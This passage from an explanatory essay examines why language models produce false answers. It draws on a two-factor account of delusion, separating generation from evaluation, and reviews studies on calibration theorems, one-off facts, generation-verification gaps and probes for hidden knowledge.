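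A simple instruction can have a similar effect. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested older OpenAI models on 50 questions, 40 of which they couldn't properly answer from the text supplied. Telling GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut its hallucination rate from 30% to zero, though it also declined to answer one of the ten questions it could have answered. The instruction contained no facts about the questions, so GPT-4o must already have been able to detect that the evidence was insufficient.

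The remaining possibility is that a warning signal exists while the model is answering but doesn't affect what it states. A probe would then separate true answers from false ones using hidden states from before anyone asked for a check, but the model would be no more likely to abstain on the answers the probe flagged. If the model instead hadn't run a check, the probe should find little until someone asked the model to judge its answer. The gap in *PhantomBench* fits either explanation, because a model's replies don't show when the signal arose.

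These causes need different remedies. A model that lacks information needs a search tool or better training data, and asking it to think again won't help much. If the model simply doesn't check its answer, asking it to think again may be enough. If it has a signal that its answer may be wrong but doesn't use it, it needs training that makes its decision to answer depend on that signal.

### Agents that learn to reject impossible plans

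In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) built generation and evaluation as separate parts of a system and tested the effect of adding a better check. They studied planning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to reach a goal, rather than language models. In one of their two games, the agent must find a sword and a shield on a grid with deadly lava and then defeat a monster.

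The agent plans with a generator that proposes target states, which are future situations to aim for along the way. Some of these are impossible. The generator might propose a grid with no agent on it, which can never happen. Or it might propose a situation in which the agent has no sword, when the agent has already picked one up and can't drop it. In the first experiment, about 3% of the proposed targets could never occur, and about 5% were real situations that the agent could no longer reach. An agent that accepts such a target may plan an impossible route to the monster.

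Zhao and colleagues took their solution from a psychiatric account in which one system in the brain forms beliefs and another evaluates them. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), defines delusions as obviously false ideas that an agent cannot reject, which is close to the second factor, evaluation failure.

Their evaluator is a small network that learns from the agent's play to estimate how many steps it would take to get from the current situation to a target. The estimate is zero if the agent has reached the target, infinite if the game has ended without the agent reaching it, and otherwise one more than the estimate for the next situation. With training, the estimates for impossible targets grow towards infinity, so the agent can reject those targets.

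The evaluator can also become delusional, as Zhao and colleagues put it. If its training includes only situations that the agent has reached, it gets no examples of impossible ones and may misjudge them later. They therefore made half of its training examples from situations within the same round of play, a quarter from other rounds of the same task, and a quarter from the generator's own proposals.

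They ran eight sets of experiments, with 20 independent runs behind each result. Six of the eight tested complete agents, of three kinds:

- Skipper compares many possible targets before choosing one. With the evaluator, it chose impossible targets less often and did better on unfamiliar layouts.
- LEAP strings targets into a single chain, so one impossible target ruins the whole plan. It also improved with the evaluator. On the full-sized sword-and-shield grid, though, LEAP failed so often that Zhao and colleagues moved the test to a smaller one.
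- Dyna learns partly from imagined moves. It performed significantly better when it ignored any move whose result had, according to the evaluator, less than a 5% chance of being reachable in one step.

The other two sets tested the evaluator alone, and its estimates moved towards the correct values as it trained.

Zhao and colleagues improved the agents without changing their generators, which is good evidence that repairing the check alone can help. The result also shows that even a modest *g* can do a lot of harm. An impossible shortcut can make a plan look better than any real one, so a planner may favour the targets it should avoid.

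But a game makes evaluation unusually easy to learn, because the agent sees whether it reached the target. A chatbot that names the wrong dissertation usually gets no feedback that its answer was wrong.

Some of these agents also lose little by rejecting a target, because they can ask the generator for another. A language model could do the same. Suppose the model in the numerical example tries again after every rejection until a candidate is accepted, and each attempt is independent. Its final answer is then false 27% of the time, the share in the table's last column, and true the other 73%. Halving *m* now raises the share of true answers to 84%, whereas it added none when the model had only one attempt. This works only if the model eventually proposes the true answer. If it never does, trying again only creates more chances for a false answer to pass the check.

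### What should the error be called?

The word "hallucination" fits the two-factor account poorly, because a hallucination need not involve a failed check. Someone can hear a voice and know that nobody is there. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, object to the word because there is no evidence that chatbots have conscious perception. They add that chatbots make their mistakes while producing language, which is a kind of action rather than perception.

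"Delusion" implies that a check on a belief has failed and keeps failing when evidence against the belief arrives. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word for false answers that a model gives with high confidence, which would exclude many of the errors people call hallucinations.

De Boer and colleagues prefer to call false text from chatbots "confabulation". In people, confabulation means producing false memories without intending to deceive, often after brain damage. They describe a mental "editor" that compares what someone has just remembered with earlier memories, what the person has already said and the task at hand. When this editor fails, the person states unchecked memories as fact. They write that chatbots have no built-in fact-checking, though recent ones show some rudimentary self-monitoring. So in a patient the word implies that a check has failed, whereas chatbots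 mostly lack one. De Boer and colleagues accept this difference and say the similarity is in behaviour, not mechanism.

They also describe confabulation as filling gaps in memory, which is a questionable account of the condition in humans. Some patients who confabulate have no gap to fill. Schnider (2003) points out that confabulating patients are no more likely than other people with amnesia to answer questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is a waterknube?", whereas the models in *PhantomBench* often answered such questions.

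According to *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010), several prominent theories attribute confabulation to faults in how a person sets up the search for a memory, as well as to faults in checking what the search retrieves. A fault in setting up the search would be closer to a generation failure.

"Bullshit" is the most radical of the names. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used it for speech by someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true. Michael Hicks and colleagues applied it to ChatGPT in 2024, and Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* presents their case that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when what it says is true, because it produces convincing text without trying to represent the world. On this view, no check fails when ChatGPT says something false, because the process never included a check for truth.

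Pantsar and Fabry reply that this still treats ChatGPT too much like a person, because a chatbot doesn't have an agenda as a bullshitter does. Hicks and colleagues suggest that people can usefully describe ChatGPT as if it had intentions, but Pantsar and Fabry answer that this doesn't mean it has any.

Part of the bullshit view can be tested without settling that argument. If truth made no difference to what a model states, the model should accept true and false candidates equally often, and *m* would equal 1 − *f*, as with the random check described earlier. GPT-4o did not behave this way in Hintsanen's test. Once told to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, it answered nine of the ten answerable questions and none of the other forty. It was therefore not indifferent, although it was responding to the evidence and not directly to truth.

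Pantsar and Fabry would drop all these metaphors and call the output "factually incorrect" or "wrong". That avoids confusion about minds, but it doesn't specify which step went wrong. "Generation failure" and "evaluation failure" are more specific, and they also avoid comparing chatbots to psychiatric patients.

### Four objections to the analogy

One objection is that delusions come from damage, while language models produce false candidates in normal operation. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors arise naturally from how models are trained. Pantsar and Fabry similarly say that factual mistakes probably don't come from bugs or faulty hardware, since software that works by finding general patterns is bound to get some things wrong.

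The objection to calling the second factor an "impairment" in a model is fair, because there is no healthy model to compare it with. But the division between proposing and accepting doesn't depend on damage. Sullivan-Bissett's alien abduction cases, for instance, may involve none. In a model, a factor can be something that makes a difference, such as the instruction to abstain in Hintsanen's test.

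Another objection is that delusions persist, while many hallucinations change from one sample to the next. A Capgras patient makes the same claim about his wife every day, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" for answers that vary like this and takes the variation as a sign that the model has no stable underlying belief.

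But some unsupported answers are stable. Hintsanen also tried an automatic filter that asked each question three times, rephrased it, and looked for overlap with the supplied text. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o often repeatedly gave the answer from one of them. The filter let through seven out of ten such answers because they were consistent and matched part of the text. They counted as hallucinations because the evidence didn't settle the question, even though either source might have been right.

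For answers that do vary, the comparison with delusion is only partial. Each false birthday got past whatever check there was, but the two-factor theory also has to explain why a patient keeps a belief after friends and doctors have argued against it. Birthdays that change with every sample show no such persistence. A closer comparison would be a model that gives a false date, sees good evidence against it in the same conversation, and repeats it anyway.

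It may also be that models have no beliefs at all, in which case they can't have delusions, which are beliefs. Pantsar and Fabry worry that talking as if they did will lead users to treat chatbots like people. However, none of the three numbers requires a belief. A spam filter has a false acceptance rate, and nobody supposes it believes an email is genuine. "Accepting" a candidate here means stating it as fact, and "rejecting" it means withholding it. This account doesn't explain what it is like to hold a delusion or why a patient finds it convincing, so the analogy can't explain those things in a machine.

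The hardest objection to answer is that in a language model, the same network usually both generates and evaluates answers. Zhao and colleagues could improve their evaluator separately because it was a separate network. Corlett raised a related complaint about the human theory, that it treats the mind as a set of separate modules, but Nie argues that this complaint misunderstands the theory. Two factors can be distinct without being in different places. Researchers can measure how often a model proposes false answers and how often it accepts them, even if the same parameters produce both behaviors.

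Because generation and evaluation share a network, it is risky to assume that one number can change without affecting the others. The same training text shapes which answers a model proposes and which it accepts, so a popular myth may be both the most likely candidate and the hardest to reject. In the numerical example, 40 of the 100 candidates were false and the check caught 20 of them. Suppose that further training replaces those 20 with true answers, because they were the obvious mistakes. *g* falls from 0.4 to 0.2, but the check misses all the false candidates that remain, so *m* rises from 0.5 to 1. The model still gives a false answer to 20% of questions, whereas halving *g* with *m* unchanged would have reduced this to 10%. For the same reason, a test of how well a model spots falsehoods written by someone else may be a poor measure of *m*, which depends on the falsehoods the model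 itself produces.

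## Why do language models produce false answers at all?

Training text contains many false statements, and a model that imitates it will repeat some of them. But Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 that a base model (one with no post-training) should produce false statements even if all its training text were true. Their proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false, and shows that a well-calibrated model that does this poorly must also generate false statements. For the two-factor account, this suggests that generation failure and evaluation failure might not be separate.

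### Turning a writer into a judge

Kalai and colleagues call the judging task "Is-It-Valid". A classifier decides whether each statement is valid or an error. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are plausible errors, each equally likely to be picked.

A base model can do this task without further training because it already gives every statement a probability. *V* is the set of valid statements, *E* is the set of plausible errors, and |*V*| and |*E*| are their sizes. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as an error otherwise.

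Imagine a town of 100 people whose birthdays all come up equally often in writing. Ignoring leap years, there are 100 true statements about who was born on which day, and 36,400 false ones. Suppose the training text gives the birthdays of 80 residents, and the model learns them perfectly. For the other 20 it learns only their names and how often people write about them. It therefore gives 20% of its probability to statements about these 20 people, spread evenly over all 365 days.

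Each birthday in the training text gets a probability of 1/100, far above the threshold of 1/36,400. Each possible birthday for the other 20 residents gets 1/36,500, just below the threshold. So the classifier accepts the 80 birthdays in the training text and rejects everything else, including the true birthdays of the other 20 residents. Those 20 true birthdays make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the classifier misclassifies 10% of the statements.

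When the same model writes, a fifth of its statements are about the 20 residents, and it gets the date wrong in 364 out of 365 of those. Its overall error rate is therefore 19.9%, about twice its misclassification rate.

### The bound and why it holds

The theorem makes this relationship general. For any base model,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the training source above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Both shares are 80% in the town, so *δ* is zero. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is 100/36,400, or about 0.3%, so the theorem gives a lower bound of 19.7% on the error rate, just under the true figure.

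The proof has separate cases for the two mistakes a classifier can make, one of which is accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so accepting one adds that much to the misclassification rate. The classifier only accepts statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, so each false statement it accepts adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate when it generates text.

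The classifier may also reject true statements, as it did with the 20 missing birthdays. These were 20% of the source, and rejecting them added half of that, 10%, to the misclassification rate. If the model is calibrated, 20% of its output also falls below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be false, because at most |*V*| true statements are below the threshold and none has a probability above 1/|*E*|. Subtracting |*V*|/|*E*| allows for these few true statements, and subtracting *δ* allows for a model that isn't calibrated.

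Pretraining should keep *δ* small. If the outputs above the threshold had too little total probability, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, and if they had too much, lowering them would. Pretraining adjusts the model to improve its predictions, so it should remove the mismatch if the model is flexible enough to make this change. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

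### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can directly count the facts missing from real training text, as we could in the town, but they can be estimated with an old method that Kalai and colleagues credit to Alan Turing. If we remove a randomly chosen birthday mention and that person's birthday appears nowhere else, the remaining data doesn't contain it. So if 20% of the mentions are the only mention of someone's birthday, roughly 20% of new mentions should be of birthdays that the data lacks.

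In the paper's best-known example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share that appears once indicates how many other birthdays never appear. The errors needn't fall on the birthdays that appear once, which the model may well have memorised.

The "about" covers some corrections. For birthdays, the full result is that, with 99% probability,

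error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *N* is the number of training examples and *s* is the share of them that are one-off facts. With *s* at 20% and a perfectly calibrated model, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while a billion guarantee about 19%. The guarantee can't be much stronger than this, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a way of training a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly above *s* when *N* is large.

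*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already connected one-off facts to hallucination. One example is a sentence saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard can usefully predict "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes whole sentences like this will mostly make them up. The 2024 paper considered a model that writes without being asked a question and cannot abstain. The 2025 theorem adds questions and "I don't know" answers, and it also covers errors unrelated to rare facts.

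Some of those errors occur because the model is badly suited to the task. Decades ago, language models often predicted each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model can't use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because the word is too far back. If half the sentences start with "She" and half with "He", it will get at least half of them wrong, however much text it is trained on. Modern models have a milder version of this problem when counting letters, because they process tokens such as "EEP" rather than individual letters.

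Invented book and article titles may belong here too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the 2025 paper, that publications tend to appear many times, for instance on web pages, CVs and reference lists. Few titles should appear only once, so the birthday argument doesn't predict that models will invent them, although they often do. The paper suggests that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. The false titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation could therefore have a different cause from the false birthdays.

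### Avoiding errors by saying less

A model could avoid errors by only repeating its training text. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) study models that do more than this, and define "innovation" as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They assume that true statements are rare among plausible ones, and that the training data gives no evidence that one unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. Under these assumptions, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. They also prove that more training data alone can't fix this while the model keeps innovating.

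That assumption fits the missing birthdays, where any guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but it fits many other facts poorly. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model can learn the rules of arithmetic and correctly judge that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that fact, so there is no statistical reason for it to hallucinate there.

Even when statements follow rules, accuracy can conflict with variety. Suppose a program sees a growing list of whole numbers and must produce new ones that obey the same hidden rule. The rule allows either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some lowest value upwards, where that value is zero or less. The program can avoid errors by producing only positive numbers, which are always valid. But suppose it is also meant to cover all the valid numbers, and the lowest it has seen so far is −57. If it produces −58,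 it may break the rule. If it never goes below the lowest number it has seen, and the rule has no lowest value, it will leave out infinitely many valid numbers. More examples don't remove the conflict, because any finite list fits a rule with a lowest value.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this conflict arises for most interesting collections of possible rules. For these collections, no program that writes one token at a time, however much computing it does between tokens, is guaranteed to eventually avoid all errors while remaining able to produce every valid statement. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown earlier that a program can avoid errors, if that is its only requirement, for any collection whose rules can be put in a numbered list.

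How much variety a model has to give up depends on how variety is defined. Kalavasis and colleagues require a program to cover every valid statement, and they show that for an important class of programs, letting it miss a finite number of them doesn't help. But *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes an earlier algorithm that, for any numbered list of rules, eventually stops making errors and still produces at least half of the valid statements. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the examples it sees may include the other half, and it isn't allowed to repeat them.

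Panigrahi and colleagues also consider uncountable collections. For any error rate above zero, they construct a collection for which that rate is the lowest an algorithm can achieve. All of these results concern the long run, with unlimited examples, so they give no estimate of how often a particular chatbot should be wrong.

### Does a bad writer have to be a bad judge?

Kalai and colleagues say that writing valid statements is harder than judging them, because writing one involves implicitly answering "Is this valid?" about each candidate. The theorem supports a version of this claim by showing that a calibrated base model can't have a low error rate if the classifier made from it has a high misclassification rate. The model's generation and evaluation are therefore not independent.

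The town example shows that a model can give false answers even when its own probabilities are enough to reject them, so false answers can't all be treated as evaluation failures. The classifier in that example rejected all 36,400 false birthdays and misjudged only true statements. If the software had run this classifier on every statement before the model made it, the model would never have given a wrong birthday. The base model proposed false candidates about 20% of the time (*g* = 0.2), and its probabilities could have provided a check with a false acceptance rate of zero (*m* = 0), but nothing in the writing process applied that check. The model couldn't identify the right date, but the low probability of every date was a usable sign of that.

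If the model instead puts all of its probability for each of the 20 residents on a single wrong date, each of these false statements has a probability of 1/100, so the classifier accepts every error the model makes. Yet the misclassification rate rises only from 10% to 10.03%, because these are just 20 of the 36,400 statements in the false half of the test. So Is-It-Valid, which uses random errors, is a poor measure of *m*. The altered model is also miscalibrated, with a *δ* of 20%, so the bound no longer implies any errors, even though a fifth of the model's statements are still false.

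The classifier depends on the model's own probabilities, which is another limit on what the theorem can show about evaluation. A separate judge might use information that those probabilities don't reflect. But if a fact is missing from the training text and follows no pattern, no judge with only the same text could pick out the right answer. The proof relies on this. One could draw the missing birthdays at random after training, and the model would be the same.

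*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about which task is harder. The paper studies a detector that sees valid examples and must decide whether a model ever produces anything invalid. It proves that this is as hard as identifying the hidden rule, which is impossible for most collections of possible rules. Producing valid statements is easier, provided that the program may leave some of them out.

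The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Kalai and colleagues' model has to match the whole range of its training text, so it can't restrict itself to safe statements, and their classification task includes errors labelled as errors. Karbasi and colleagues' detector gets no labelled errors, but when they add some, detection becomes possible for any numbered list of rules. Kalavasis and colleagues find that labelled errors also make it possible to combine accuracy with full variety. A base model learns from text that people wrote, which mostly lacks such labels, so it may not get many of them until post-training.

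Post-training can also produce models that the theorem doesn't require to make errors. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model is badly miscalibrated. Its output contains none of the answers that fill its training text, so *δ* is close to 1. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program with a database of questions and a calculator that abstains on everything else. OpenAI accordingly argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. The theorem therefore explains why a base model produces false answers but not why a chatbot still states them after post-training, which Kalai and colleagues blame largely on tests that reward guessing.

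### When the model has the facts

Missing facts can't explain every false answer. For example, when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes such mistakes to strong associations from training that override what the question requires.

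One test has 500 everyday questions of this type, each with two options. In one question, a payroll office only scans receipts, while a toll agency needs the original for a refund. The user asks whether to give payroll the original or a copy. The right answer is a copy, but a model chose the original. Error rates were 3.6% for Google's Gemini, 8.8% for OpenAI's GPT, 16.2% for Anthropic's Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

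In a larger test, Hu and colleagues asked the models 2,925 questions. Each question described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a detail that ruled one out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it states that this physicist did not formulate special relativity. The models had to choose between the two names without searching the web. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, to check whether the models had it.

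Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time. In 61% of those cases, it had answered both separate questions correctly. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was about 80%. No model got both separate questions wrong in more than 5.5% of its errors. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings produced no errors, so the models could easily compare the two people when given the facts. With more reasoning, Claude's error rate fell to 6.2%, but Gemini's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and Gemini helped write the questions, so its lead over the others may not mean much.

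There is good evidence that the models had the facts and failed to use them, but it is less certain that strong associations caused the failure. Hu and colleagues derive mathematically that the more common association determines the answer, but their main derivation assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the competing associations, which is close to assuming the result. They also couldn't measure how often the associations occurred in the training text. Fame is the most obvious candidate for a strong prior, but although the wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, every model setting made fewer errors on those questions than on the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come instead from specific links, such as the one between a person and a prize. The errors would then be what some researchers call associated hallucinations, false answers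 driven by a strong learned link with the subject.

These errors are more like those in the altered town, where the model favoured one wrong date, than those in the original town, where it spread its guesses evenly. A model that gives the wrong scientist a higher probability can't detect the mistake by comparing the probabilities of the two answers. Separate questions about each scientist might reveal it, since the model often answers those correctly. The test counted any answer other than the two names as an error, so it measured how often the models chose the wrong scientist and left open whether they would have abstained if allowed to.

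## Can a model recognise a fact that it fails to produce?

People can often recognise an answer they couldn't produce. Someone who can't think of an actor's name may spot it at once in a list. Psychologists distinguish recall, which is producing the name, from recognition, which is spotting it, and some theories hold that the two rely on partly separate mechanisms. In the tip-of-the-tongue state, a person is confident that they know a word but can't produce it.

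If language models had the same trouble, they would show generation failure without evaluation failure. A model would never generate the true answer as a candidate. But if someone else suggested answers, it would accept the true one and reject false ones.

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. A gap is expected on tasks like sudoku, where filling in a grid takes much more work than checking a finished one. It is less expected for facts, because confirming that Paris is the capital of France seems to take the same information as naming it. However, a model that judges a candidate answer only has to choose between two replies, while a model that produces an answer has to find the right sequence of tokens among a huge number of possibilities.

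### Teaching models invented facts

This is hard to study with real facts, because nobody knows how often a given fact appeared in a model's training text. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore invented 150 facts and taught them to eight open models. One was that a drug named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training text stated each fact in ten different sentences and contained none of the questions the models were later asked. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families and had between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

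After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked every model what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali cures it, and whether some other drug does. Their generation score is the share of open questions that the model answers correctly. Their verification score is

(1 − *α*) × share of true candidates accepted + *α* × share of false candidates rejected

where *α* is how often the candidate is false. They set *α* to 0.5, so a model that accepts everything scores 50%. In terms of the false acceptance rate *m* and the false rejection rate *f*, the score is then 1 − (*m* + *f*)/2. Both rates here are for candidates that the researchers chose, not for the model's own.

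They also asked control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, to check that the models hadn't just started to link the drug with every disease.

In all eight models, verification improved before generation. For a while, a model could judge candidate answers well above chance but produce almost none of the correct ones. The gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout training in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so developers would not have noticed the gap from the loss.

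Verification also lasted longer. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented answers. Their verification scores fell more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in models that had been trained longer on the invented facts. So a model may recognise an answer that it can't give, both when it has partly learned a fact and when it has partly forgotten one.

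The researchers then rewrote every sentence about a fact to give a new answer and trained the models again. When asked an open question, the models switched to the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. But they still accepted the old answer when asked whether it was right, and they accepted the new one too. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

Here the model fails only at evaluation. An ordinary test of factual questions would miss this failure because the model generates the right answer. It probably fails because no training sentence said the old answer was wrong. Much real text also leaves this out. For example, an article about a company's new chief executive may never state that the previous one has left.

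Commercial models showed a weaker version of this with the Billboard Hot 100, the American chart of popular songs. The researchers asked them whether a song held a particular position in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting the song that held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. The difference faded for songs that held the position five weeks earlier or later.

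These experiments used short, clean sentences and added the facts after the models' main training, so they show the order in which models gain and lose the abilities but not how long a gap between them lasts in ordinary pretraining.

### A basketball score from 2013

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what commercial models were trained on, so they picked facts that the web covers to different degrees. They used closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They created the false candidates by changing the true figures slightly, for example by moving a basketball score by up to ten points.

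The pattern resembled the one in training. Models could neither produce nor verify the most obscure facts, such as old lottery draws. They were better at verifying better-covered facts than at producing them, and they scored high on both tasks for recent share prices.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a game from 2013, and Alice is right. On games from about that time, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If they ask it about each of their scores separately, and the two judgements are independent, the possible results are:

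| | Rejects Bob's score (88%) | Accepts Bob's score (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts Alice's score (80%) | Alice wins: 70.4% | Both accepted: 9.6% |
| Rejects Alice's score (20%) | Neither accepted: 17.6% | Bob wins: 2.4% |

Asking the model for the score does no better than chance, but asking it about the two proposals favours Alice by about thirty to one when the answers settle the dispute.

Comparing 50% with the other two figures overstates the model's advantage at verification, however, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. A model that could verify only the half of the scores it could produce, and guessed at random on the rest, would get 75% of its judgements right. GPT 5.4 got 84%, which suggests that it recognised some scores it couldn't produce, but the advantage is about 9 points rather than 34.

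The advantage disappears when the results for all three kinds of fact are averaged. GPT 5.4 produced 45% of the answers and got 73% of its judgements right, and a model that knew 45% and guessed the rest would get 72.5% right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 65% and got 83% of its judgements right, compared with the 82.5% expected by the same calculation. These averages could combine a real gap in some years with the reverse in others. The invented facts are better evidence for a gap, because the models judged them well above chance while producing almost none of the answers.

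### Right answers that never come up

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model has stored but doesn't express. They asked three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, roughly 1,700 questions each. The questions were about who someone had married, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which label represented a musician. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used another model to mark them. In 64% of cases the samples didn't include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

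They then defined knowledge in a way that didn't depend on a single reply. They pair every right answer on the list with every wrong one, and measure the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. This is like the AUROC of a detector, but calculated within one question.

The result depends on whether the scores are external or internal. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to its output. One is how likely the model is to give a particular answer, with or without an adjustment for length, and the other is how likely it is to reply "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe trained on the model's hidden states for a separate set of questions.

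One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores were:

| Candidate | Likelihood of giving it | Likelihood of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
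| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma's answer would usually have been "BMW", and it never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When prompted to judge the candidates, it gave the correct answer "Volvo Buses" a very high rating, but rated the wrong answer "BMW Group" just as highly. The two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and only the probe scored the right answer higher in all eight.

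The probe gave the highest measure of knowledge for every model and type of question, on average 40% higher than the best external measure. This difference is relative, so if the external measure put half the pairs in the right order, a probe scoring 40% higher would order 70% of them correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues call this excess "hidden knowledge".

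Among the external scores, the likelihood that the model would call an answer true always did best. The models were therefore better at judging answers than at giving them, even without a probe. Llama was particularly good at judging answers, which is why its hidden knowledge was small.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was still 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required that the model had never produced the right answer in other words and that it gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

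The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe pick an answer from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, or to 32.0% if the reference answer was added whenever the samples didn't include it.

But the samples included at least one right answer for 44.3% of questions. The probe chose a wrong answer in about 21% of questions even though a right one was available, while adding the missing right answers led it to choose correctly in only about another 8%. Even in this study, the probe more often failed to pick an available right answer than lacked one it would have picked. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, as Gekhman and colleagues suggest, in which case the model had no knowledge for the probe to detect.

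### When nobody supplies the right answer

In all these tests, the researchers supplied the correct answer whenever the model didn't generate it. A chatbot user who asks who made the Volvo B58 doesn't supply a list of candidates that includes Volvo Buses. If the model doesn't generate the correct answer itself, even a perfect check can only reject the wrong answers and make the model abstain.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models without this help. They had base models of the Qwen 2 family answer 3,610 factual questions several times, kept the answers that each model rated highly, and measured how much accuracy improved. The gain was under one percentage point at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had expected this, reasoning that a model's answer depends only on whether it learned the fact, so checking adds little.

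Davidson and colleagues reply that the models had probably seen these facts often enough for the gap to close. If so, the largest model, which was right only 41% of the time, could neither produce nor recognise the answers to most of the other questions. The two results are also compatible if the models recognise some answers that they never propose, because a filter can only select from proposed answers.

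A second difficulty is that a model may accept a true candidate because it tends to agree. Across the three kinds of fact, GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of true candidates but also 36% of false ones. Its 80% acceptance of true basketball scores is evidence that it recognises them only because it also rejected 88% of the false ones.

Testing whether a model ranks answers correctly avoids the problem of agreement, since a tendency to say yes raises every score and leaves the order unchanged. But a model that ranks answers correctly may still accept wrong ones or reject right ones. Gemma gave "BMW" a 94% chance of being true, so it would probably have agreed if a user had suggested BMW. The probe ranked the six candidates correctly but scored them all below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every one. A model can therefore have perfect knowledge by this definition and still fail at evaluation.

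The models' tendency to abstain also didn't carry over from producing answers to judging them. The GPT 5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro often declined to give old lottery numbers, but no model ever declined to judge a set of numbers. The smallest, GPT 5.4 Nano, declined most open questions about the less well-covered facts, yet it judged every candidate answer and did no better than chance.

### Larger models and longer thinking

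Gekhman and colleagues studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters because sampling and marking 1,000 answers to each question takes a lot of computing. Much larger models might be better at producing what they know.

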